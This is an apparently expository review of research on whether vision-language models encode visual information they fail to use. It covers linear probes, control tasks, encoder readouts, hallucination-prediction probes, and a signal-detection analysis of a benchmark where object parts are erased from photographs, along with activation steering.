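A probe is itself a trained model, so some of its accuracy may come from its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word a random label, the same in every sentence, and trained probes to predict these labels from a language model's hidden states. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On part-of-speech tagging, a small neural network was about as accurate as a linear probe but much better at memorising random labels, so its tagging accuracy was weaker evidence about the hidden states.

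A comparable control for pictures would give each object category a random label and test the probe on new photographs from the same categories. Researchers more often use a permutation baseline, in which they shuffle the labels across photographs, retrain the probe and test it on new ones. This measures how much the score varies by chance. With 166 test predictions on a balanced task, for example, accuracy has a standard deviation of about four points around 50 percent. But a permutation baseline doesn't measure how much the probe can memorise, because a random label on one photograph doesn't help predict the label on another.

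A probe's accuracy also depends on how researchers split the data. POPE has six questions about each photograph, and if some are in the training set and others in the test set, a probe can do well by recognising the photograph. A grouped split avoids this by keeping everything derived from one photograph in the same set. Researchers also need to account for the mix of answers, since a probe that always predicts "no lamp" is 90 percent accurate if 90 percent of the rooms have no lamp.

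### The items the model gets wrong

Even a well-controlled probe can have high average accuracy but do no better than guessing on the inputs the model gets wrong. Suppose a model is right about 800 of 1,000 rooms and a probe is right about 900. If the probe is right about all 800 rooms that the model gets right, it is right about only 100 of the other 200, which is what guessing would give. The probe's mistakes are likely to fall on the same rooms as the model's because some objects, such as a small lamp in a dark corner, are hard to detect.

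The probe therefore needs a separate score on the model's errors, which should be compared with how often the probe outputs "no" on similar rooms that do have a lamp. When a model wrongly answers "yes", the right answer is always "no", so a probe with a general bias towards "no" can score well on these errors even if it cannot tell whether a lamp is present. The estimate from Kim and colleagues' detector included such a comparison, with about 62 percent detection on LLaVA-1.5's wrong answers against about 10 percent false alarms. An imperfect probe will still misclassify some errors, so its score gives only a range for the share of use failures.

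### VLMs against their own encoders

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared VLMs with a direct readout of their vision encoders. It used four VLMs that each pair the language model Vicuna v1.5 with a different encoder: DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP or a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The developers froze the encoders while training the VLMs, so each encoder is the same inside its VLM as outside it.

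The six tasks depend on the picture more than on background knowledge. Three of them involve picking which of four lettered dots in one picture matches a reference dot in another. The match may be the same part of a similar object (semantic correspondence), a part with the same function (object affordance), or the same point in a scene under different light or from another angle (low-level matching). For these, the readout compares the encoder's vector at the reference dot with its vectors at the four candidates and picks the most similar. The readouts for the art style and 3D tasks also compare features, and only the depth readout needed training.

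| Task | Guessing | DINOv2 readout | VLM with DINOv2 | CLIP readout | VLM with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic correspondence | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 38.4 | 29.7 |
| Low-level matching | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 53.2 | 18.1 |
| Object affordance | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 29.5 | 17.1 |
| Which object is closer | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 85.2 | 62.3 |
| Art style | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 76.1 | 53.8 |
| Odd 3D object out | 32.5 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 50.3 | 32.8 |

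Every VLM scored below its encoder's readout on every task. Averaged over the four encoders, the gap was 15 points on semantic correspondence and 45 on low-level matching. Most of these readouts use no training labels, so unlike an ordinary probe, they can't have learned the answers from labels. But SigLIP's readout got 24.8 percent on object affordance, which is no better than guessing, so that pairing doesn't show unused information.

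The readouts also have an easier task than the VLMs. Fu and colleagues located the dots for the readout, whereas the VLM had to find them, read their letters and match them across two pictures stitched into one. This extra work may explain some of the gap. On the 3D task they also tried models that accept several pictures without stitching. Qwen-VL reached 43.0 percent, but LLaVA-NeXT and Phi-3 stayed close to chance.

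To find where the VLMs went wrong, they applied the same readouts after the projector and at every decoder layer. The readouts' accuracy stayed mostly steady until the final layer, where it dropped on some tasks. They also trained up to ten extra vectors at the start of the prompt on 1,000 examples of each task, but the VLMs' accuracy hardly rose. Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the projector or the language model on 5,000 examples per task, adjusting 16.7 million parameters each time. Tuning the language model gave the largest gain on most tasks.

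This is consistent with a use failure, but the part that is easiest to repair isn't necessarily the part that failed. The matching procedure may be easier to teach to a language model, which reads the whole sequence, than to an encoder whose output still has to pass through an untrained decoder.

The attention maps are more informative. After fine-tuning, the language model attended more to the dots and their letters, which suggests that the original model had failed to bring the relevant patches together. That would be a failure to route visual information, with no competing signal. Fu and colleagues also blame language priors, because the VLMs chose the letters A to D in similar proportions with the real image and with a blank one. But a model can produce similar totals without giving the same answer to the same question both times, and a preference for a letter regardless of the question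 is a response bias.

None of the six tasks includes a question about something missing from the image. They show that VLMs, at least those of that generation, can leave visual information unused, but they don't test whether this is why a model reports a lamp that isn't there.

### Probing each component

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained linear probes on the outputs of the encoder, the projector and the language decoder, and compared the probes' results with the model's written answers. They also trained probes on shuffled labels as a control.

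| Model and task | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Decoder probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, common objects | 98.0 | 97.5 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, counting one to four objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, dog breeds and bird species | 92.1 | 88.0 | 30.0 | 27.3 |
| InstructBLIP-7B, common objects in Pascal VOC photographs | 98.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 70.0 |

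The projector does little damage in any of these cases. For breeds and species, the large drop in LLaVA-1.5 happens inside the decoder, and a probe on the decoder's output does almost as badly as the model's own answers. The model therefore doesn't seem to identify the right breed or species and then fail to report it. InstructBLIP comes closer to doing that on Pascal VOC, where the probe recovers the right object from the decoder's output in 95 percent of cases but the model names it in 70 percent.

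The breed results also show how much a probe's accuracy can depend on its labels. Chandhok and colleagues trained their probes on labelled photographs of each breed and species, whereas LLaVA had to rely on names learned in its earlier training. Only 0.17 percent of its fine-tuning data concerned dog breeds. An encoder can place all sooty albatrosses close together even if nothing in the model connects that cluster to the words "sooty albatross", and the probe's training supplies that connection. The model's error is still a use failure, but no competing signal has overridden the visual information. A stronger language model helps somewhat. On dog breeds, the accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT's written answers improved from 31.0 percent at 7 billion parameters to 49.4 percent at 34 billion, while the encoder probe stayed at 90 to 91 percent. Missing names are less of a concern for lamps, which are common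 in training captions.

The pattern was different for spatial relations, where the encoder probes were right in only 47 to 50 percent of cases. Random guessing among above, below, left and right would give 25 percent. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoders are weak here. But they show examples where the model answers correctly and the encoder probe is wrong. Unless those answers were lucky guesses, the encoder's output must have contained the information in a form the probe couldn't extract, because the decoder can't create it.

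The design of the probe may explain why. Its input is a single average over all patches and doesn't include the question, so it can't distinguish a question about the dog's position relative to the bench from one about the bench's position relative to the dog. A probe that could separate horizontal from vertical arrangements but picked the order at random would score 50 percent.

### Probing for masked objects

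Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to the lamp question in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*. They took 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection that many VLMs train on, and covered one object in each with a black patch. In their benchmark, POPEv2, models have to say whether the object is present in the original and in the masked version. LLaVA-1.5-7B was right on 95.4 percent of the originals and 49.0 percent of the masked versions. Larger models weren't reliably more accurate. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL was right on 94.2 percent of the masked photographs, but the 72-billion-parameter version was right on only 64.2 percent.

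They then trained linear probes to detect an object class from the hidden states of the encoder, the projector and each decoder layer. They trained the probes on ordinary photographs and tested them on masked ones, which is a good precaution because a probe trained on masked photographs could learn that a black patch means "absent". The accuracy of probes on the image tokens was 100 percent early on and fell to 94.92 percent in the decoder's later layers. The model's own answers, taken from its probabilities for "yes" and "no", were right in 80.79 percent of cases.

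If those two figures come from the same questions, the probe must have been right on at least about 74 percent of the questions the model got wrong. Even if the probe was right on every question the model got right, those questions account for only 80.79 of its 94.92 points. The other 14.13 points must come from the 19.21 percent of questions that the model got wrong. In the made-up example of the 1,000 rooms, the same reasoning guaranteed only 50 percent.

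There are two reasons for caution. The right answer to a question about a masked object is always "no", so a probe that tends to answer "no" whenever part of a picture is hidden would score well. Separate figures for objects still visible in the masked photographs would show whether this happened. The model's 80.79 percent is also surprisingly high. Li and colleagues describe the probed model as having a fixed-resolution encoder, and the only models in the comparison with a fixed image resolution, the LLaVA-1.5 models, got 49 to 53 percent of POPEv2's masked photographs right. The probing test may therefore have used easier questions than the benchmark.

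The probes don't establish Li and colleagues' further claim that the fault lies in the output matrix. They average the hidden states over all image tokens or all text tokens, while the output matrix reads only the last position. The information could be present in the average but never reach that position, in which case the error would be a routing failure.

Their other evidence has a similar gap. In captions of a picture with a remote control, absent objects that often appear with remotes, such as a TV or a laptop, got higher scores than other absent objects. But a word's score depends on the hidden state as well as the output matrix. If the hidden state already leans towards "TV", the score will be high even with a good output matrix.

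### Predicting an error is different from reading the picture

Some probes predict whether the model is about to make a mistake, rather than whether the object is present. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) built such probes for eight VLMs. They collected 10,000 questions from six benchmarks and had GPT-4 judge whether each model's answer contained a hallucination. They then trained small neural networks to predict that judgment from hidden states recorded before the model produced its first word.

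The probes' performance depended heavily on the position of the hidden state. Their average AUROC was 0.87 on the last token of the question, at the final decoder layer, and 0.69 on both the last visual token and the encoder's averaged output. FastVLM-7B was the exception, with 0.61 on the question token and 0.70 on the visual token.

An AUROC of 0.87 doesn't prove that the models represent the right answer before they give the wrong one, because a probe can predict errors without detecting the right answer. Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". It answers "yes" 70 times, 50 of them correctly, and is right all 30 times it answers "no". A probe that reads only which answer the model is going to give, and rates every "yes" as more likely to be wrong than a "no", has an AUROC of 0.69. If it can also read how confident the model is, it should do better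 still, without needing any information about the picture.

The encoder probes reveal even less about what the model saw. Their input doesn't include the question, so their predictions can't depend on whether it concerns the sofa or the missing lamp. They can only learn which pictures tend to come with errors. In Kogilathota and colleagues' collection, the type of picture alone helps predict errors, because the models hallucinated on 46.9 percent of the video questions and 6.9 percent of the questions about text in images. Kogilathota and colleagues hypothesize that good predictions from the encoder's output indicate a "vision-centric" model, whose perceptual failures show up early. That hypothesis therefore needs a test within one type of picture.

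The probes at the question token do better within a single type of question. Their AUROC was about 0.86 both for questions on attributes and for those on general visual understanding, so they do more than identify the type of question. On video questions their AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

For yes/no questions, an error probe can in principle also serve as a probe for content, because if "yes" is wrong, the answer is "no". But it would have to identify answers that are more likely wrong than right, and AUROC doesn't show whether it can. On questions about objects, attributes and relationships, the models hallucinated in only 6 to 12 percent of cases on average. A probe could rank answers well by giving the safe ones a 3 percent risk of being wrong and the doubtful ones a 30 percent risk. Reversing the doubtful answers would still introduce more errors than it corrected. A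 good ranking is enough for the uses Kogilathota and colleagues propose, which are declining risky questions or passing them to a stronger model.

### Detecting blur

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, combined a probe with a change to the picture. For each question, an object detector finds the region that the question is about, and a program blurs it. The Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) measures how far the model's probabilities for its next word move:

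VSI = KL( *P* ‖ *P*′ ) = Σ *P*(*w*) log( *P*(*w*) / *P*′(*w*) )

Here *P*(*w*) is the probability of word *w* with the original picture and *P*′(*w*) is its probability with the blurred one. The index is 0 if the probabilities don't change. Zhang calls a case insensitive if the index is below 0.05. With natural logarithms, a fall in the probability of "yes" from 90 to 80 percent gives an index of 0.04, which counts as insensitive, while a fall from 90 to 70 percent gives 0.12.

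Across six VLMs and three benchmarks, 40 to 97 percent of cases were insensitive. Blurring the whole image left only 6 percent of cases insensitive in a test on Qwen3-VL-8B, so the models were using the images to some extent.

Zhang tested whether the encoders represented the blur, using 83 pictures on which Qwen3-VL had been insensitive to it. A linear probe was trained on each model's encoder to distinguish the blurred version of a picture from the clean one, with both versions kept on the same side of the train-test split. The probes were 72 to 79 percent accurate, while the models' top answer changed on 2 to 11 percent of the same pictures. The published gap is the probe's accuracy minus the percentage of pictures on which the top answer changed.

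That subtraction exaggerates the difference. A probe that guesses is right half the time, but a model that never reacts changes none of its answers, so the gap would be 0.5 even if the encoder registered nothing. The last column of the table doubles the probe's accuracy and subtracts one, so that both scales start at zero.

| Model | Probe accuracy | Answers changed | Published gap | Gap with guessing removed |
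|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

The remaining gap is hard to interpret because the probe detects blur, while the question is about whether an object is present. A blurred dog is usually still recognisable as a dog. A model could therefore encode the blur perfectly and still correctly answer "yes" to "Is there a dog?", which would produce the largest possible gap.

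Questions about absent objects make this worse. Half of POPE's questions name an object that isn't in the photograph, yet the detector returned a region for more than 97 percent of all questions. For most of the absent objects, it must have picked out something else. If a question asks about an absent lamp and the detector picks out part of a wall, blurring that region shouldn't change the answer.

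The error rates are consistent with this reading. On POPE, Qwen3-VL made no errors in the most sensitive fifth of cases and was wrong 10.5 percent of the time in the least sensitive fifth, so nearly nine in ten of the "insensitive" answers were still right. On MMVP, a benchmark of fine visual distinctions, the relation was reversed, with error rates of 15.0 percent in the least sensitive fifth and 25.0 percent in the most sensitive.

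Zhang selected the 83 pictures because Qwen3-VL's output had barely changed on them, so its 2 percent rate of changed answers largely reflects that selection. On pictures where the output did change, the encoder probes were 86 to 91 percent accurate. Zhang takes this as evidence that the probe isn't too weak. It also means the blur was harder to read from the encoder on the pictures where the answer stayed the same, so part of the insensitivity may begin in the encoder.

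A more informative version of the experiment would change the picture so that the right answer changes, for example by removing the lamp. The probe would then have to detect whether a lamp is present, and it would be scored on the pictures where the model still answered "yes".

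## When an essential part is removed from a photograph, does the model register it?

Luo and colleagues built MissingBench-Verified around removing parts of objects, which, unlike blurring, changes the right answer. Each of its 452 items pairs an ordinary photograph with a copy from which they erased one part the object needs to work, such as a kettle's spout, a bicycle's handlebar or an aircraft's vertical stabiliser.

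A missing handlebar is more conspicuous than a missing lamp, because nearly every bicycle has a handlebar. But a model that relies on what bicycles normally look like is also more likely to report a handlebar that isn't there.

### How the benchmark works

The items come from 175 photographs on Wikimedia Commons and cover 387 different part names. Ninety-eight of the photographs supplied several items, up to ten each, with a different part erased in each item. Luo and colleagues used Google's generative image editor Nano Banana 2 for 64 percent of the edits and a manual eraser tool for the rest.

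A model receives one image at a time, either an original photograph or an edited copy with one part, such as a handlebar, removed. It has to write a brief justification and then answer whether the part is clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. Only "not visible" is correct for an edited copy, and either of the other two answers is correct for an original.

The original photographs act as a control. If a model finds the handlebar in the original, it can match the word to the part, and the part is large and clear enough to detect from that angle.

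Three people answered the same question about all 904 images, in shuffled order and without knowing which ones were edited. They answered "not visible" for 97.6 percent of the edited copies and for none of the originals. These figures are an upper reference because the same people's answers determined which edits were redone. An edit was redone if at least two of them still saw the part or found the editing too obvious, and this happened at least once for 21 items.

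### What nine current models answered

The nine models correctly answered "not visible" for an average of 50.6 percent of the edited copies, ranging from 39.6 percent for MiMo v2.6 Pro to 70.1 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 54.2 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol 46.9 percent. On the originals, the models were right 94.2 to 99.8 percent of the time.

Every model chose "clearly visible" more often than "hard to see" when it was wrong. MiMo v2.6 Pro labeled the missing part "clearly visible" in 57.1 percent of the edited copies and "hard to see" in 3.3 percent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the two answers almost equally often, at 23.5 and 22.3 percent.

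The models tended to fail on the same items. All nine missed the gap in 73 items, and all nine detected it in 72. If their errors were independent, we would expect all nine to miss less than one item, based on the product of their error rates. Something about the pictures or the parts must therefore make some gaps much harder to detect than others. A gap could be hard to detect because it is small and leaves little evidence in the visual tokens, or because every model has a strong prior that the part is present.

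When Luo and colleagues repeated the test, no model's overall rate moved by more than four points, although individual answers changed more often.

### Adding a detector's report

In a second test, Luo and colleagues also gave the models a simulated report that an object detector had not found the part, with a detection confidence of 0.03. They placed the report either before the question or after the model's first answer. When it came after, they quoted that answer back and asked the model to reconsider.

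The report raised the average rate of "not visible" answers from 50.6 to 57.7 percent when it was placed before the question. It raised the average to 66.1 percent when it came after the first answer, and every model improved more than with the earlier report. Kimi K2.5 changed most, from 45.1 to 75.0 percent. Depending on the model, 44 to 85 percent of the initial errors still remained. The request to reconsider, rather than the timing, may explain why the later report had more effect.

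The models received the report only with edited copies, where it was true. A model would improve on these copies whether it checked the picture again or simply accepted any report. Giving the same report with the originals, where it would be false, would help show which the model was doing.

The remaining errors could reflect different kinds of failure. A model might reject the report because its visual tokens contain no trace of the gap, or because a strong expectation outweighs both the report and the visual evidence. Distrusting such a report can also be reasonable. Luo and colleagues ran three real detectors on these images, and the best of them at its default setting, OWLv2, failed to find the part in 25.9 percent of the edited copies and 14.2 percent of the originals. A real "not detected" from OWLv2 would so be less than twice as likely when the part is missing as when it is there.

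### Asking for a list of parts

The wording of the question might cause errors. Asking about a handlebar suggests that there is one, so a model may tend to answer "visible" whatever the picture shows. Luo and colleagues therefore asked five of the models to list every part of the object they could see, using a prompt that named no parts. They ran this test on 464 pairs, before they dropped 12 items from the final set.

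The models left the erased part off the list in 50.6 to 80.2 percent of the edited copies and still listed it in the rest. They also left out parts that were present in 10 to 14 percent of the originals. Subtracting this second rate from the first gives a corrected detection rate of 40 to 67 percent. The five models ranked in the same order as on the three-way question.

A bias towards answering "visible" can't explain these errors, because the task doesn't offer that answer. Two explanations remain. The model may recognise a bicycle and then list the parts bicycles usually have, which would be a language prior, or its visual tokens may resemble those of a complete bicycle.

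### Inside Qwen3-VL-8B

To choose between these explanations, Luo and colleagues examined the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model with open weights. It did worse than the other nine, answering "not visible" for 29.4 percent of the edited copies, though it got 97.1 percent of the originals right.

A linear probe distinguished edited copies from originals using the hidden state at the last prompt token, where the model's response begins. Its AUROC was 0.87 after the first layer and between 0.89 and 0.94 from the second layer to the last. The data split was grouped, and the AUROC with shuffled labels was 0.50.

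The model's own answers separated the images less well. Without written reasoning, its probability for "not visible" averaged 0.42 on edited copies and 0.09 on originals, with an AUROC of 0.82; the 29.4 percent is the result with reasoning. When a logit lens was applied to the three answer digits, the AUROC ranged from 0.29 to 0.64 up to layer 32, then rose to 0.75 at the output. The difference between the two sets of images was readable almost from the start, but it consistently affected the answer scores only in the last few layers.

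One would expect this if the model encoded the gap and then failed to use it. But Luo and colleagues point out that their results don't establish that explanation, because the probe learned to separate edited from unedited images. Editing out the handlebar can also change the picture in other ways, and the probe could rely on any of those changes.

### Traces of the edit

The probe succeeds after a single layer, which suggests that it relies on traces of the edit. By then, the model has had little opportunity to compare the word "handlebar" with the picture and carry the result to the last position. But an overall property of the image, such as its sharpness, could reach that position in one attention step.

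Luo and colleagues also trained probes on the visual tokens, one on the region where the part had been and another on a control region far from it. The AUROC was 0.727 for the erased part's region and 0.734 for the control region. A probe that detected the gap itself should normally do better where the gap is. The similar scores are strong evidence of a confound but not proof, because a vision encoder mixes information across patches, so a patch showing the rear wheel may carry some information about the handlebar.

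Many generative editors compress the whole image into a smaller representation, alter part of it and decode the result, which slightly changes even the pixels outside the edited region. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) tested how much detectors of AI-generated images depend on these changes by restoring only the original pixels outside the edited region. The accuracy of two commercial detectors fell from over 90 percent to about 55 percent. The tests used three older open editors, so the size of the effect in Nano Banana 2 is unknown.

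Nano Banana 2 may leave another kind of trace. According to TechSpot, all images generated with it carry an invisible watermark called SynthID, which *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) describes as embedding imperceptible signals in an image. Nobody has shown that Qwen3-VL's encoder picks up these signals, but if it does, a probe trained on hundreds of pairs of watermarked and unwatermarked images could exploit them.

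Resolution could also reveal which images were edited. The editor often returned a larger image than it received, in one case 1024 by 1024 pixels for an original of 450 by 450. For the probing test, Luo and colleagues scaled each copy back to its original's size, so the number of visual tokens doesn't reveal the edit, but rescaling can still change fine texture.

This objection applies less to the model's own answer. Nobody trained Qwen3-VL to say "not visible" when an image has a watermark or unusual texture, so its AUROC of 0.82 probably reflects the missing part. If so, a good deal of evidence about the missing part is in the visual tokens and reaches the output. The objection still applies to the difference between 0.82 and the probe's 0.89 to 0.94, so that difference may not show that the model leaves evidence unused.

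### What the object detectors add

The three detectors take the name of a part and return boxes with confidence scores. Luo and colleagues used the highest score in each image to separate originals from edited copies. The AUROC was 0.635 for OWLv2, 0.593 for YOLOE and 0.490 for Grounding DINO. At their default settings, OWLv2 still reported the erased part in 74.1 percent of the edited copies and Grounding DINO in 89.2 percent.

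These failures are only weak evidence for an encoding failure in Qwen3-VL, even though the detectors have no chat model that could override what they detect. YOLOE found the part in only 16.6 percent of the originals, so its failure to find the part in an edited copy is little evidence that it registered the removal. The detectors are also different networks from Qwen3-VL's encoder. Qwen3-VL's own answers separate the same images much better, so its visual tokens must hold evidence that the detectors miss or don't use. The detector results show that matching a part's name against image regions is unreliable here, but they don't show whether Qwen3-VL's errors arise in encoding or generation.

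### Separating sensitivity from bias

The score of 29 percent depends on how well the model tells the images apart and on how much evidence it takes for the model to answer "not visible". The AUROC of 0.82 doesn't depend on the second factor, so the two figures can differ widely without contradicting each other.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two. It assumes that each image produces some amount of internal evidence for a signal, and that the observer reports the signal when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence varies from image to image, so the distributions for images with and without the signal overlap. Here the signal is the missing part. A *hit* is "not visible" on an edited copy, and a *false alarm* is "not visible" on an original. With *H* and *F* for the two rates,

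*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

The function *z* converts a rate into standard deviations of the normal distribution, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. *Sensitivity*, *d*′, is the distance in standard deviations between the averages of the two distributions. It is 0 for an observer who can't tell them apart. The *criterion*, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A positive *c* means the observer is reluctant to report the signal, and here that means leaning towards "visible".

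OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives an example from a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One person recognises 84 percent of the old faces and mistakes 16 percent of the new ones for old. Another recognises 98 percent of the old faces and mistakes 50 percent of the new ones for old. Both have a *d*′ of 2, but their overall accuracy differs, at 84 and 74 percent, because the second person is more willing to say "old".

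The distinction matters when choosing a repair. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, mention factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in their criterion, and the remedies for that would not work if their sensitivity had declined. Stanislaw and Todorov also warn that subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate doesn't remove bias, and the corrected score in the listing test uses this kind of subtraction. *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds* (2013) makes the similar point that whether people report a stimulus as invisible depends on where they set their threshold.

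Luo and colleagues don't report *d*′ or *c*, so the values in the following table were calculated from their published rates. The usual correction, adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, keeps a rate of zero from producing an infinite *d*′.

| | "Not visible" on edited copies (%) | "Not visible" on originals (%) | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.1 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
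| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 60.4 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.0 | 5.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.9 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 46.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 45.1 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42.7 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 39.6 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| People | 97.6 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 0.7 |

All nine models are biased towards answering "visible". GPT-6.1 Sol reported far fewer gaps than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it also raised only one false alarm in 452 originals, and its *d*′ is at least as high. A *d*′ based on one false alarm is imprecise, so the two models may well be equally sensitive. The ranking by gaps reported therefore partly reflects how readily each model reports a gap.

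Bias explains only part of the gap between the models and people. With the threshold at the midpoint, a model with a *d*′ of 1.5 would be right on 77 percent of complete objects and 77 percent of incomplete ones, and a model with a *d*′ of 2.6 would be right on about 90 percent of each. The models register something about the missing parts, but they distinguish incomplete objects from complete ones far less well than people do.

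Low sensitivity doesn't establish an encoding failure either. The evidence may have been lost between encoding and the answer. A prior can also lower *d*′ if its strength varies between items, whereas a constant bias affects only *c*. If a model has a very strong prior for handlebars and a weak one for charging ports, that variation spreads out the distributions for photographs with and without the part and makes them overlap more, even if the visual evidence is equally good for handlebars and charging ports.

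### The same measures for Qwen3-VL-8B

If the two distributions are normal with equal variance, *d*′ also equals √2 times *z*(AUROC). This puts the different results for Qwen3-VL-8B on one scale.

| Source of the separation | Published result | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, layers 2 to 36 | AUROC 0.89 to 0.94 | 1.7 to 2.2 |
| Answer without reasoning | AUROC 0.82 | 1.3 |
| Answer after reasoning | 29.4% hits, 2.9% false alarms | 1.4 |
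| Answer after reasoning, reworded prompt | 45.6% hits, 7.5% false alarms | 1.3 |

The model's answer after reasoning is no less sensitive to missing parts than its immediate answer. It reports only 29 percent of the gaps because its threshold for reporting one is high (*c* = 1.22), not because reasoning destroyed evidence. A reworded prompt, which called the model a careful visual inspector in a system message and told it to think step by step, raised that share by 16 points. Sensitivity (*d*′) stayed about the same, while the threshold fell to *c* = 0.78.

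Much of Qwen3-VL's failure therefore occurs because the model has some evidence at the output that a part is missing, but often not enough to cross its response threshold. That is a use failure, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the probe. The probe is needed to test whether the model holds further evidence that never reaches the output. The probe's *d*′ is 1.7 to 2.2, compared with about 1.3 at the output, but traces of the edit could account for all of that difference.

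A high threshold can be reasonable, because bicycles without handlebars are rare in real photographs and an ideal observer should demand strong evidence before reporting one. If both kinds of error are equally bad, Qwen3-VL's threshold would be ideal where complete objects outnumber incomplete ones by about five to one. The benchmark has equal numbers of each, but in the photographs people take, the ratio is usually far higher than five to one.

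### What steering changed

Luo and colleagues also steered Qwen3-VL. They subtracted the average hidden state for originals from the average for edited copies, and added the resulting vector at layer 27 while the model answered with reasoning. They computed the vector on one set of photographs and tested it on 179 pairs from other photographs. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on edited copies and originals, rose from 62.6 to 71.7 percent.

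Steering does not appear to have helped the model use evidence it had been ignoring. This inference is based on the signal detection measures, again calculated here from the published rates.

| Steering strength | Hits (%) | False alarms (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.9 | 2.8 | 62.6 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 36.9 | 5.6 | 65.6 | 1.25 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 45.8 | 7.8 | 69.0 | 1.31 | 0.76 |
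| 8 | 65.2 | 21.8 | 71.7 | 1.17 | 0.19 |

For the unsteered model, *z*(0.279) is −0.59 and *z*(0.028) is −1.91. Their difference, *d*′, is 1.33, and the negative of half their sum, *c*, is 1.25. At the highest strength, *z*(0.652) is 0.39 and *z*(0.218) is −0.78, so *d*′ is 1.17 and *c* is 0.19.

Steering moved the threshold almost to the midpoint but didn't increase sensitivity (*d*′). The small fall in *d*′ is within the margin of error, since with 179 pairs each value has a standard error of roughly 0.15 to 0.2. Balanced accuracy still rose because, for a given *d*′, it is highest when the threshold is at the midpoint. At the model's original *d*′ of 1.33, moving the threshold to the midpoint would give a balanced accuracy of about 75 percent, more than steering achieved.

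The calculation assumes that the evidence is normally distributed, with the same variance for edited copies and originals. Stanislaw and Todorov note that a single pair of rates can't test this assumption, but the four steering strengths allow a rough check. If the assumption holds, plotting *z*(*H*) against *z*(*F*) should give a straight line with a slope of 1. The four points lie close to a line with a slope of about 0.86, so the evidence may vary slightly more for edited copies. That would make *d*′ appear to fall as the threshold moves, even if nothing else changed.

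Steering had less effect when Luo and colleagues used the vector that separated the images best, the probe's own direction at layer 27. The reasoned answers hardly changed. At layer 18, the same kind of vector raised the rate of "not visible" in immediate answers from 37.4 to 54.7 percent on edited copies and from 5.6 to 13.4 percent on originals, but the AUROC stayed between 0.825 and 0.829. What the probe detects at layer 27 seems to have little influence on the answer. It could be evidence about the handlebar that the model doesn't use at that layer, or a trace of the edit that is irrelevant to the question.

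Other steering experiments show similar shifts. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) steered Qwen2.5-VL-7B while it judged photographs of earthquake-damaged buildings, using a vector derived from the model's hidden states for frightening scenes unrelated to buildings. The share of unsafe buildings that the model flagged rose from 27 to 76 percent, but *c* fell from 1.35 to −0.16, and *d*′, which measures how well the model distinguished safe buildings from unsafe ones, fell from 1.52 to 1.03. A random vector of the same length had no significant effect on the share flagged, so the effect depended on the vector's direction. The test had only 65 buildings.

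Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found that steering text-only language models also shifted their criterion without a significant change in sensitivity. The criterion reflects both how much evidence a model requires before answering "Yes" and any bias toward the word "No". The researchers separated the two by reversing some questions so that "No" meant the opposite. For MissingBench-Verified, a reversed question would be "Is the handlebar missing?" A model biased toward one answer regardless of wording would then err in the other direction.

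### Better-controlled comparisons

The benchmark already contains material for a better probing test. Suppose one copy of a bicycle photograph lacks the handlebar and another lacks the front wheel. Both are edited, so a trace of editing that covers the whole picture wouldn't distinguish them. If the question is about the handlebar, the right answer is "not visible" for the first copy and "visible" for the second. A probe trained to predict the right answer to such questions would have to combine the question with the picture. It might still learn to detect signs of editing where the named part should be, but it couldn't succeed just by recognising that an image had been edited.

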